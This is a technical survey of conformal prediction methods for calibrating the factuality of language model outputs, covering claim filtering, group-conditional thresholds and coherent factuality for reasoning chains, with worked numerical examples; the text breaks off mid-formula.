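# Conformal prediction for language model outputs: calibrated factuality, and why filters for finished text are poor at stopping generation

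## What conformal prediction guarantees and how it is applied to text

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a stated error rate to the output of a predictive model. The user chooses a tolerable rate, say 10%, and supplies examples with known right answers. The method uses these examples to set a threshold on a measure of the model's confidence, and decisions made with that threshold are wrong at most 10% of the time on average. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s on, and most of its early uses were with models that assign a label or predict a number. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and sometimes mix false statements into fluent answers.

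The method assumes very little, and it works even if the model is a black box whose confidence is badly off. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a way to turn any heuristic notion of uncertainty into a rigorous one. That is accurate, but "rigorous" has a narrow meaning here, and much of the trouble with applying the method to text comes from reading more into the word.

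### Split conformal prediction

The version in common use is split conformal prediction, which keeps the examples for setting the threshold apart from the data that trained the model. (The original, "full" version refits the model for every candidate answer, which is out of the question for a large neural network.)

It needs two ingredients. One is a calibration set: n held-out examples with known right answers. The other is a score, a number for each pair of an input and a possible answer. Statisticians usually let the score rise as the answer fits worse, so a confidence between 0 and 1 becomes a score of this kind when one subtracts it from 1. The procedure is then:

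1. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the n calibration examples.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, return every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose an image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the method is calibrated on 19 labelled photographs with α = 0.1. The score of a photograph is one minus the probability of its true label. The threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18. If the threshold is 0.85, the method returns every label with a probability of at least 0.15 for a new photograph. This may be a single label for a clear picture and three or four for a murky one. An error means that the true label is missing from the returned set.

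Why is the error rate at most 10%? Add the new photograph's score, computed with its true label, to the other 19. Nobody can see this score yet, but it exists. If the order of the 20 photographs carries no information, the new score is as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, so each of the 20 ranks has probability 1/20 (leaving ties aside). The method errs exactly when the new score lies above the 18th smallest calibration score, which means that it ranks 19th or 20th, and that happens with probability 2/20. In general the new score falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up,

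1 − α ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The middle quantity is the coverage, the probability that the returned set contains the right answer. For n = 19 and α = 0.1, the bounds are 90% and 95%, and the coverage is exactly 90% because (n + 1)(1 − α) = 18 needs no rounding. The upper bound limits how conservative the method can be. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proves the same bounds for language model answers, although its upper bound needs an extra condition.

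The "+ 1" in the formula is needed to reach the target coverage. With 20 calibration examples and α = 0.1, using the 18th smallest score (90% of 20) as the threshold would give a coverage of 18/21, or 86%. The formula gives the 19th smallest instead, which raises coverage to 90.5%. The "+ 1" also sets a minimum number of calibration examples, which is nine for α = 0.1. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the only way to keep the guarantee is to return every possible answer.

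The proof assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent. The guarantee does not cover a threshold set on trivia questions and then used on medical ones. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, warn that the assumption is unrealistic in many language applications, because most generation methods make each piece of text depend on what came before. The usual solution is to treat a whole prompt and its answer as one example. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, assume only that the prompts are exchangeable, so the sentences within an answer can depend on one another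 in any way.

### How this differs from calibrated probabilities

The coverage proof holds regardless of the quality of the scores, which only affects how useful the sets are. If the scores are random noise, the sets still contain the right label 90% of the time, but only because they are large enough random samples of the labels, so they aren't useful.

The conformal guarantee is different from having calibrated probabilities, although the word "calibration" is used for both. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. Conformal prediction instead provides a guarantee about decisions made using a model's scores. Calibrated probabilities are neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding well which claims to keep. Suppose half the claims are false, and a scorer gives 0.99 to every true claim and 0.97 to every false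 one. Its probabilities are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.98 separates true from false perfectly. A scorer that gives 0.8 to every claim in a collection where 80% are true is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help decide which claims to keep.

Calibrated probabilities are also harder to certify. Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that when a model's probabilities vary continuously, no amount of data is enough to certify a small gap without assumptions about the distribution. Sorting the probabilities into K bins and replacing each with the frequency observed in its bin does keep the expected gap below √(K/2n), where n is the number of examples. With 10 bins and 500 examples, that bound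 is ten percentage points. Conformal prediction provides a weaker guarantee, but one that holds at any sample size.

### What "marginal" means

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over both the new cases and the calibration sets one might have drawn.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over new cases, so errors can be very uneven. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that are always right for group A and never right for group B have 90% coverage. Most users would want conditional coverage, which is the same rate for every input, but this is impossible to guarantee in general without further assumptions. A partial remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, if the groups can be identified in advance and each has enough examples. For language models,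 *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the procedure to the characteristics and difficulty of the task. This improves coverage across dissimilar prompts, but the formal guarantee is still marginal.

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. Someone who calibrates once and keeps using the same threshold has only one draw, and its true coverage may be above or below 90%. If the scores are distinct, coverage across draws follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the 19 photographs, there is a 42% chance that the threshold covers less than 90% of new cases and an 8% chance that it covers less than 80%. With 1,000 examples, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest roughly that number.

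### Conformal risk control: bounding an expected loss

In split conformal prediction the right answer is either in the set or not. Many errors come in degrees, such as the share of a tumour that a scan-reading model misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to these. The user chooses a loss, a number that says how bad an output is, with some maximum B. The expected value of the loss is the risk. A setting λ governs how cautious the system is, and the loss must never increase as λ grows. The rule is to take the smallest λ for which

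(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i. The B stands in for the new case, whose loss nobody knows, by assuming the worst. The proof follows the earlier one. If one could see all n + 1 cases, one could pick the smallest λ at which their average loss is at most α, and exchangeability would then hold the new case's expected loss to α. The rule above never picks a smaller λ than that, and more caution never raises the loss. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction.

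In a test on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the share of polyp pixels that the model missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average was just under the guaranteed limit of 10%.

The guarantee requires that more caution never raises the loss. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the user chose. Filtering text can easily violate the condition. For example, if an answer makes four claims, one of them false, and the loss is the fraction of remaining claims that are false, deleting a true claim raises the loss from 25% to 33%. A loss that only records whether any false claim remains meets the condition, because deletion can't add a false claim. Replacing the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any more cautious one restores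 the guarantee, but it makes the filter much more cautious than necessary if the original loss fluctuates a lot. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts, showing that a monotone loss makes the procedure stable and that stability gives risk control. This suggests that risk control is also possible for losses that are not monotone, if one can establish stability another way.

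### Learn then Test: bounding the risk with stated confidence

Conformal risk control still bounds the risk only on average over calibration sets. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) instead guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold actually in use has risk at most α. It treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The calibration examples must be independent draws from one distribution, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability, but the loss need not be monotone and the user can tune several thresholds at once.

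For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds the tolerance α. A threshold is valid when the test rejects this hypothesis. If the test fails to reject it, the data have not ruled out excessive risk, so the threshold is excluded.

Suppose the threshold determines when a model stops working on a problem and gives its answer, and an error is an answer different from the one it would have reached with more time. The tolerance is 10%, there are 450 calibration cases, and δ is 5%. For a yes-or-no error, a natural p-value is the binomial one, which is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true error rate were exactly 10%. At 30 errors (6.7% of cases), the p-value is 0.009, so the test rejects. At 40 errors, it is 0.24, so the test does not reject, even though the observed rate of 8.9% is below the tolerance. A threshold with a true error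 rate of 10% would do at least that well in about a quarter of calibration sets.

Losses that vary by degree require a more general p-value. The simplest, from Hoeffding's inequality, would give 0.37 for the 30 errors, while the sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus version that Angelopoulos and colleagues use gives 0.02.

Testing many thresholds creates a further problem. With 20 thresholds that all carry a 10% risk, independent tests at the 5% level would pass at least one of them by luck up to 64% of the time. The blunt correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing avoids that cost. The user orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, normally from most to least cautious, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. With made-up error counts:

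| Confidence needed to stop | Errors in 450 cases | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12 | below 0.001 | reject the hypothesis: valid |
| 0.90 | 30 | 0.009 | reject the hypothesis: valid |
| 0.85 | 40 | 0.24 | cannot reject: testing ends |
| 0.80 | 33 | none computed | not valid |

The user would pick 0.90. The last threshold would have passed on its own, but the procedure stops before reaching it. This stopping rule removes the need for a correction. To accept any threshold whose true risk exceeds 10%, the procedure must accept the first such threshold in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ.

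The added confidence requires a stricter limit on errors. On these 450 cases, a threshold passes Learn then Test with at most 34 errors at the 5% level, or 36 at the 10% level, while conformal risk control would accept up to 44 where its monotonicity condition holds. As *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) explains, Learn then Test keeps the risk below a target with a stated confidence, while conformal risk control bounds the expected risk. Even under Learn then Test, the risk is an average over new cases, so the guarantee does not cover any particular question or topic.

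### Why text is hard, and where a method can act

Step 3 of split conformal prediction goes through every possible answer, which is feasible for a thousand image labels but not for text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, and answers have no fixed length. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) add in *Conformal Language Modeling* that one can explore this space only by sampling or approximate search, and that a small change in wording can abruptly change the meaning. Even if it were possible to go through every answer, Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the resulting sets would be far too large to use.

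All the methods for open-ended text therefore calibrate something other than a list of answers, but they act at different stages. Some act on finished text. Mohri and Hashimoto, for example, let the model complete its answer and then delete the claims that score worst. The threshold determines how much they delete.

Other methods control which answers are sampled. Quach and colleagues draw whole answers one after another until the collection is likely enough to contain an acceptable one. Their "stopping rule" ends the drawing of further answers and never cuts an answer short. Emmenegger and colleagues calibrate the sampling distribution by restricting it to answers whose combined score clears a threshold.

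A method can also stop a model while it is still writing. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer and often continue well after the result has stopped changing. A stopping rule has to make repeated decisions from partial text, and those decisions must not use more compute than stopping early saves. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) claims that most conformal methods for language models are unsuitable for this task because they filter text after it is written and need external language models to score the intermediate steps.

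## Removing doubtful claims from a finished answer

Filtering finished text goes back to Mohri and Hashimoto, whose method starts with a single answer from the model and only removes claims from it.

### How an answer can stand for a set

Split conformal prediction guarantees that a set contains the right answer, but someone who asks a chatbot a question wants a single answer that is true. Mohri and Hashimoto use entailment to connect the set to the single answer. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They treat each possible answer as the set of all statements that entail it, so the answer is correct when this set contains the truth.

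An answer y can be represented by the set of statements that imply it, E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y}, and it is correct exactly when the full truth y* is in that set. For the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born, y* is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The answer "Kentucky" is correct because its set includes y*, along with less specific or false statements such as "Hodgenville, Kentucky" and "Louisville, Kentucky". The answer "Indiana" is wrong because its set includes places in Indiana but not the farm. Since the set covers the truth exactly when the answer is correct, a guarantee for one is a guarantee for the other, and nobody has to list the set's members.

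A language model can be more cautious by leaving out detail, just as an image classifier can by adding labels to its set. A less specific answer represents a larger set because more statements entail it. "The United States" is therefore safer than "Kentucky", and an empty answer is always correct because every statement entails it.

The user chooses which reference counts as the truth, such as the relevant Wikipedia pages or everything that can be found through Google. The guarantee holds for any method of judging whether the reference supports a claim, even an inaccurate one. A true claim counts as an error if the reference doesn't mention it.

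### The algorithm

Deleting claims is a simple way to make an answer less specific. The filter works in five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A language model splits the answer into short, separate claims.
3. A scoring function gives each claim a number, which is higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
4. The filter deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.
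5. A language model merges the remaining claims into running text.

(Mohri and Hashimoto keep a claim that scores exactly at the threshold. The difference only matters for ties, and deleting it makes the example below simpler.)

To set the threshold, one needs a calibration set of answers in which someone has labelled every claim as true or false. Each of these answers gets a calibration score, which is the lowest threshold at which, and above which, every kept claim is true. "Safe threshold" is a handier name for it, since the claims have scores too. In symbols, it is

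r = inf{t : for every t′ ≥ t, all claims kept at t′ are true}.

The filter then uses the k-th smallest of the n safe thresholds, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.

Here is a made-up calibration answer with four claims:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | yes |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.80 | yes |
| She took her degrees in Berlin | 0.60 | no |
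| She married in 1895 | 0.40 | yes |

At a threshold of 0.50, the filter keeps the first three claims, including the false one. At 0.60 or higher, it removes the false claim, so the safe threshold is 0.60, the score of the highest-scoring false claim. An answer without false claims has a safe threshold of 0, because the filter can keep every claim.

Suppose nine calibration answers have safe thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90. For α = 20%, k is 8, so the threshold is 0.75. If a new answer has claims that score 0.92, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.30, the filter keeps the first two. With α = 10%, the threshold rises to 0.90 and the filter keeps only the first claim, while with α = 40%, it falls to 0.60 and the filter keeps the first three.

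The proof is the same as for the 19 photographs, with safe thresholds in place of scores. With probability 8/10, the new answer's safe threshold is at or below the eighth smallest of the others, in which case a threshold of 0.75 removes all its false claims. The upper bound on coverage also requires that a correct answer stay correct as the threshold rises. Deleting claims meets this condition as long as the merging step is faithful.

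The example also shows that the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration answer. A scorer that is usually good but occasionally gives a false claim 0.90 therefore forces the filter to delete many true claims elsewhere.

### Why one false claim is a strict standard

A single false claim makes the whole answer an error. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, each true with probability 97%, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 30 are true is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. For a 90% chance, each claim would have to be true with probability 99.65%. (Real errors probably cluster, since a model that confuses two people gets many things wrong at once, and this would make clean answers more common than the calculation suggests.)

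If the scores carried no information, the filter could give this answer at least a 90% chance of containing only true claims only by cutting it to three claims, because 0.97³ is 91% and 0.97⁴ is 89%. It would delete the other 27 claims, about 26 of which are true.

Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker standard, partial factuality, which requires at least a chosen fraction of the kept claims to be true. The safe threshold becomes the lowest one at which the kept claims meet that fraction and continue to meet it at every higher threshold. The higher thresholds now need checking because deleting a true claim lowers the fraction. Suppose the Curie answer must be 75% true. Keeping all four claims would meet the requirement, but a threshold of 0.40 deletes the true claim about her marriage and lowers the fraction to 67%. The safe threshold therefore stays at 0.60, and the weaker standard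 keeps no additional claims. If the requirement is 60%, the safe threshold drops to 0. Their experiments required 70% for biographies, 90% for general questions and 80% for mathematics. The filter removed fewer claims than under the full standard, but they judged the gain small.

### The assumption that merging adds nothing

The calibration set has labels for individual claims, but the user reads merged text. To connect the two, Mohri and Hashimoto assume that the merged text is correct exactly when all the claims that went into it are. An answer with 30 claims then needs only 30 claim labels. Without the assumption, someone would have to check the merged text at every threshold that changes it, which could mean reading 30 different texts.

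The method assumes that GPT-4 adds no claims when it turns the filtered list back into prose, but the only safeguard is a prompt telling it to use nothing but the supplied facts. Emmenegger and colleagues object that repairing filtered text with a language model brings back the risk of fabricated claims. If GPT-4 does add something false, the guarantee still covers the list of claims but not the prose. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list next to the text so that they can compare the two.

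The paper's examples show how loosely a model can follow such an instruction. In one, GPT-4 had to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵ and got the middle term wrong. The filter removed that step and the wrong total. The merging model, told to do no reasoning of its own, then substituted the two surviving values into the sum, which the original answer had not done. This extra step was harmless because whatever follows from true claims is true. In another example, the filter deleted the claim that an Indian high jumper had had polio, but the merging model still wrote that he pursued his sport "despite his condition".

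### What the filter did to GPT-4's answers

In the experiments, which date from the winter of 2023–24, GPT-4 wrote, split, scored and merged the answers. Mohri and Hashimoto took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: FActScore, which asks for short biographies; Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries; and MATH, which contains mathematics problems whose solution steps served as claims. They labelled all the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. They counted false and unverifiable claims as errors, but not subjective ones.

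The best scores came from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many of them supported a claim. With these scores, the results were roughly as follows:

| Dataset | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The FActScore baseline is 25% in the results section but 30% in the introduction. The introduction also reports 95% on MATH, presumably achieved by removing more claims.

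The filter reached 80% on biographies by removing about half the claims from most of them, not by emptying the hard ones and leaving the rest alone. For instance, GPT-4's account of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian of the Middle Ages. The filter removed these details but still left a brief answer, that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933.

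To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset at random 1,000 times into 25 answers for setting the threshold and 25 for measuring the share that were fully correct. The average shares were close to the targets, but individual splits varied, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This is about what one should expect from such small samples, since exchangeability alone implies a standard deviation of 7 points for a target of 90% and 11 points for a target of 80%. Part of the variation is noise from testing on only 25 answers, but even with unlimited test data, the true rate for a threshold set on 25 answers would have a standard deviation of nearly 8 points around a target of 80%. The method does work with very few labelled examples, as they emphasise, but anyone who calibrates once on 25 answers and keeps the threshold runs a considerable risk of missing the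 target by several points.

Even with newer models, the filter can leave most answers empty. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) applied claim filtering to systems that look up documents before they answer. At a target of 95%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave a non-empty answer to only 17% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

### One threshold, many topics

Under a marginal guarantee, reliability can differ widely between topics. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Google's Gemma-3 12B wrote 300 texts in each of eight categories. A single threshold with a target of 80% gave fully correct text 88% of the time for movies but only 65% for artworks. A separate threshold for each category brought both to 80%. The adaptive method came almost as close without using the category, with 80% for movies and 81% for artworks.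 It predicts a threshold for each prompt from an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning) and rescales the claim scores accordingly.

Separate thresholds are easy to set when each question belongs to one group, but they don't suffice when groups overlap, as they do for people, who each have a sex, a nationality and a profession. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, had two small open models write biographies of 8,541 people and formed 77 overlapping groups from single attributes and pairs of attributes. Standard conformal filters were almost exactly on target overall, but within groups they missed it by up to 10 percentage points on average. One remedy repeatedly finds the group with the largest error, weighted by group size, and resets the threshold for its members. Another predicts the threshold with a regression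 that includes group membership. Both reduced the errors within groups for every model and every type of score, but the improvement was smaller than the one similar corrections made to the calibration of claim probabilities.

### Thresholds that depend on the question

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) develops the regression idea into a method with exact guarantees. The method builds on the fact that the usual conformal threshold solves an optimisation problem. For each calibration answer, the penalty is 1 − α for every unit by which its safe threshold lies above the filter's threshold, and α for every unit by which it lies below. The single number that minimises the total penalty is the (1 − α) quantile of the safe thresholds, which split conformal prediction uses, apart from the "+ 1".

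The filter's threshold can also be a weighted sum of features of the question and answer, such as topic, length, or how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. If one feature marks membership of a group, changing its weight shifts the threshold for that group alone. When the weights minimize the total loss, no such shift can lower it, which requires that a share 1 − α of the group's safe thresholds lie at or below the filter's threshold. The error rate is therefore α within the group as well. Groups may overlap, because the argument applies to each feature separately.

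The new answer has to take part in the fit, as it did in the ranking argument, but its safe threshold is unknown. The method tries out possible values for it, refits each time, and uses the largest value that doesn't exceed the threshold fitted with it. After a small randomisation to remove rounding, the result is

E[f(X) · (1{no false claim kept} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every weighted sum f of the chosen features X, where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Setting f to 1 everywhere gives back the marginal guarantee, and setting it to 1 for one group and 0 elsewhere gives the guarantee for that group. Full conditional coverage, which is out of reach, would require the equation to hold for every possible f. The choice of features thus determines how far the guarantee extends. It remains an average over calibration sets, and a long list of features slows the computation and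 can leave fewer claims.

The requirement that the filter keep no false claims can also be replaced with a limit on any loss that never rises when the filter deletes something and is zero for an empty answer. Cherian and colleagues tested their method on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages. They allowed up to three false claims per biography because the scores tracked the truth so poorly. With a single threshold, the error rate depended on how popular the subject's page was. The conditional method kept the error rate on target for pages with anywhere from under 100 to over a million views a month, by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

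### Lower guarantees for harder questions

Holding each group to the target does not limit how many claims the filter removes. In an example from Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. The filter had to delete nearly all of the reply to give a 90% guarantee, but it kept almost all of it with a 63% guarantee.

They therefore let the error level itself depend on the question. Part of the data serves to estimate, for each kind of question, the smallest α at which the filter would keep at least 70% of the claims. The rest serves to calibrate the filter with these varying levels, and each answer then comes with its own stated probability of being free of false claims. On MedLFQA, a benchmark of medical questions, these probabilities mostly lay between 50% and 85%, and they were accurate: of the answers with a stated probability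 of about 70%, about 70% were free of false claims. (GPT-3.5-Turbo judged what counted as false by comparing each claim with a reference answer.)

This accuracy depends on including the stated level among the features. If the threshold is a single constant, the method guarantees only that the average stated probability matches the average success rate. In a simulation of that case, the stated probabilities of individual predictions were unrelated to how often those predictions were right. Adding the level as a feature fixed this.

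Their other method, conditional boosting, learns a weighted combination of four existing scores that keeps as many claims as possible at a fixed error rate. Changing the weights also changes the threshold, which complicates training. But the threshold solves a linear program, so a few calibration answers determine it, and one can calculate how it moves when their scores change. The weights can therefore be trained by ordinary gradient descent. On MedLFQA, with a 90% guarantee, the learned scores raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. The group guarantees have to be part of the training. In a simulation with numerical data, scores trained only for short prediction intervals under a marginal guarantee produced intervals that missed the true value far too often where the data were noisiest.

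Even with these improvements, the biographies remained difficult. When Cherian and colleagues tried to remove every false claim while keeping most of the text, the method could seldom give a probability above 50% that no false claims remained.

### Multiplying the scores

The strongest successor so far is the method that Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) present in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*. They object that earlier filters judge each claim on its own. In the earlier example of an answer with 30 claims that each have a 97% chance of being true, a filter that deletes everything below 0.95 keeps all 30, although the chance that they are all true is only 40%. The new filter sorts the claims from highest to lowest score, multiplies the scores in that order, and stops before the running product falls below the threshold, so the test is stricter for longer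 answers. With a threshold of 0.90, it would keep three of the 30 claims.

If the scores were exact probabilities and the claims were independent, the product of the kept claims' scores would be the probability that all of those claims are true, and one could set the threshold to 1 − α without calibration. Neither condition holds, so Noh and colleagues calibrate the threshold on labelled answers in the usual way, separately for each group. The scores are a weighted average of ratings from three open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3), which often disagree about which claims are false.

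They compared the three generations of filters on identical answers, which came mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives the share of claims kept at a target of 90%, with the share of answers free of false claims in brackets:

| Benchmark | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA (medicine) | 2% (90%) | 31% (90%) | 50% (90%) |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 1% (90%) | 11% (89%) | 25% (90%) |
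| ExpertQA (expert questions) | 13% (91%) | 17% (85%) | 15% (90%) |

The new method also performed more evenly across groups. On MedLFQA with a target of 80%, the single threshold achieved 84% for the answers with the lowest risk of false claims and 73% for those with the highest. The new method achieved 79% and 80%.

The comparison with the single threshold probably exaggerates the progress, because that baseline kept only 2% of claims, while Cherian and colleagues kept 24% on the same benchmark, at the same target, before they trained their scores. The rise from 31% to 50% is more informative, but it combines the effects of a new filtering rule, separate group thresholds and better scores. At least some of the gain comes from the scores, because the share of claims kept rose when Noh and colleagues replaced one scoring model with a plain average of three, and rose again when they optimised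 the weights. On ExpertQA, the new filter kept a slightly smaller share than its predecessor, though the predecessor missed the target there.

Noh and colleagues also reject adaptive error levels as unsuitable for high-stakes uses. When they let the earlier method vary its levels on WikiBio to keep about as many claims as their own method, only 72% of its answers were free of false claims, compared with 90% of theirs. Software that acts on filtered text without anyone reading it does need a fixed error rate, but their objection is less convincing when a human reader sees the stated probability. For the shingles question, the choice was between a nearly complete reply with a 63% guarantee and a nearly empty one with a 90% guarantee. Many readers would find the first more useful, provided they know its guarantee is 63%.

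Separate thresholds also require more labelled answers, because each group needs at least nine for a 10% error rate, and groups not much larger than that get very cautious thresholds. A filter that meets its target for medical questions overall may still miss it for questions about drug interactions, unless those questions have their own group.

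## Removing steps from a chain of reasoning without breaking it

A filter that evaluates claims one at a time does little harm to a biography, because the date of someone's wedding doesn't depend on where they were born. But in the solution to a mathematics problem, most steps rely on earlier ones, so deleting a true step can leave a later one without support.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example from the MATH dataset. The points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a straight line, and the task is to find p + q. GPT-4's solution had eight steps:

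1. The slope is −3/2 (from the second and third points).
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).
4. Solving this gives p = 8.
5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11.
6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11.
7. Solving this gives q = −16.5.
8. Therefore p + q = −8.5.

Step 7 leaves out the subtraction of 5 (q is −21.5), which makes step 8 wrong too. With a target of 90%, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed both errors. It also removed step 2 but kept step 3, so the reader is told to set two slopes equal after seeing only one of them. Every remaining claim is true, so the output counts as a success under the filter's criterion. In a compound interest problem, the same filter deleted the interest formula but kept the lines explaining what the letters "in the formula" stand for.

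### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, coherent factuality. A sequence of claims y₁, …, yₙ meets it if each claim yᵢ is deducible from the claims before it, the question, and accepted background knowledge. They leave "deducible" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need an argument for a schoolchild. The accepted background also depends on the question. For example, it can usually include the fact that √2 is irrational, but not when the question asks for a proof of that fact.

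A coherently factual answer contains no false claims, because whatever follows from true statements is true. But an answer can contain only true claims without being coherently factual, as the slope example shows. The standard does not require an answer to be complete or even relevant. If a solution is coherently factual, so is any opening part of it, even one that stops before the result.

### The deducibility graph

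To identify which claims would lose support if another were deleted, the filter needs a directed graph in which an arrow from one claim to another means that the second relies on the first. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims, and its descendants are all the claims that rely on it in the same way.

In an ideal graph, one extra node would stand for the question and the background knowledge, and exactly the correct, supported claims would descend from it. Nobody with such a graph would need conformal prediction, since they could just keep those descendants. The method uses an approximate deducibility graph instead, which records what each claim relies on but not whether it is correct. The graph has no loops and must meet two conditions. Both concern sets of claims that include all the ancestors of their members:

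- If the claims in such a set can be put in some coherently factual order, then every order that follows the arrows is coherently factual.
- If no order of the set is coherently factual, adding more claims does not help.

A graph with a few unnecessary arrows can still meet these conditions, but the filter may remove some true claims because the graph shows them depending on claims they don't need. A missing arrow is worse, because the filter can then keep a step without its premise.

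### How the filter works

GPT-4 splits its answer into claims, as before. GPT-4o then receives the question and the numbered claims, along with two worked examples, and returns a grid of zeros and ones that shows which claims rely on which. The prompt asks it to mark reliance even where the reasoning is wrong. Each claim also gets a risk score, based on how few of five alternative answers to the same question support it. (The scores now run the other way from the previous section, with higher numbers for more doubtful claims.)

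For each possible threshold, the filter keeps the claims whose risk is at or below it, then drops any claim whose ancestors were not all kept. Raising the threshold can only add claims, so the filtered answers are nested, from the empty answer to the full one. An answer with n claims has at most n + 1 filtered versions.

Here is the slope problem again, with made-up scores. The last column is explained below.

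| Step | Relies directly on | Correct? | Risk | Weighted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | yes | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | – | yes | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | yes | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 3 | yes | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 5 | – | yes | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1, 5 | yes | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 6 | no | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 4, 7 | no | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.30, a claim-by-claim filter would keep steps 1, 3, 5 and 6, which is the broken answer from above. The graph filter also drops step 3, because step 2 is missing. At 0.50, the graph filter keeps step 2, and with it steps 3 and 4. At 0.70, it lets in the first false step.

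For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest threshold at which the kept steps are no longer coherently factual. This threshold is 0.70 here, and infinity for an answer without errors. The cutoff is the k-th largest of these n thresholds, with the same k as before. The method then reduces a new answer to its largest version with a threshold below the cutoff.

The graph can also improve the scores. If the steps derived from a claim look reliable, that is some evidence for the claim itself. Descendant weighting uses this by averaging a claim's own risk with the median risk of its descendants:

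σ(v) = (1 − β) · σ_ind(v) + β · median{σ_ind(v′) : v′ is a descendant of v}.

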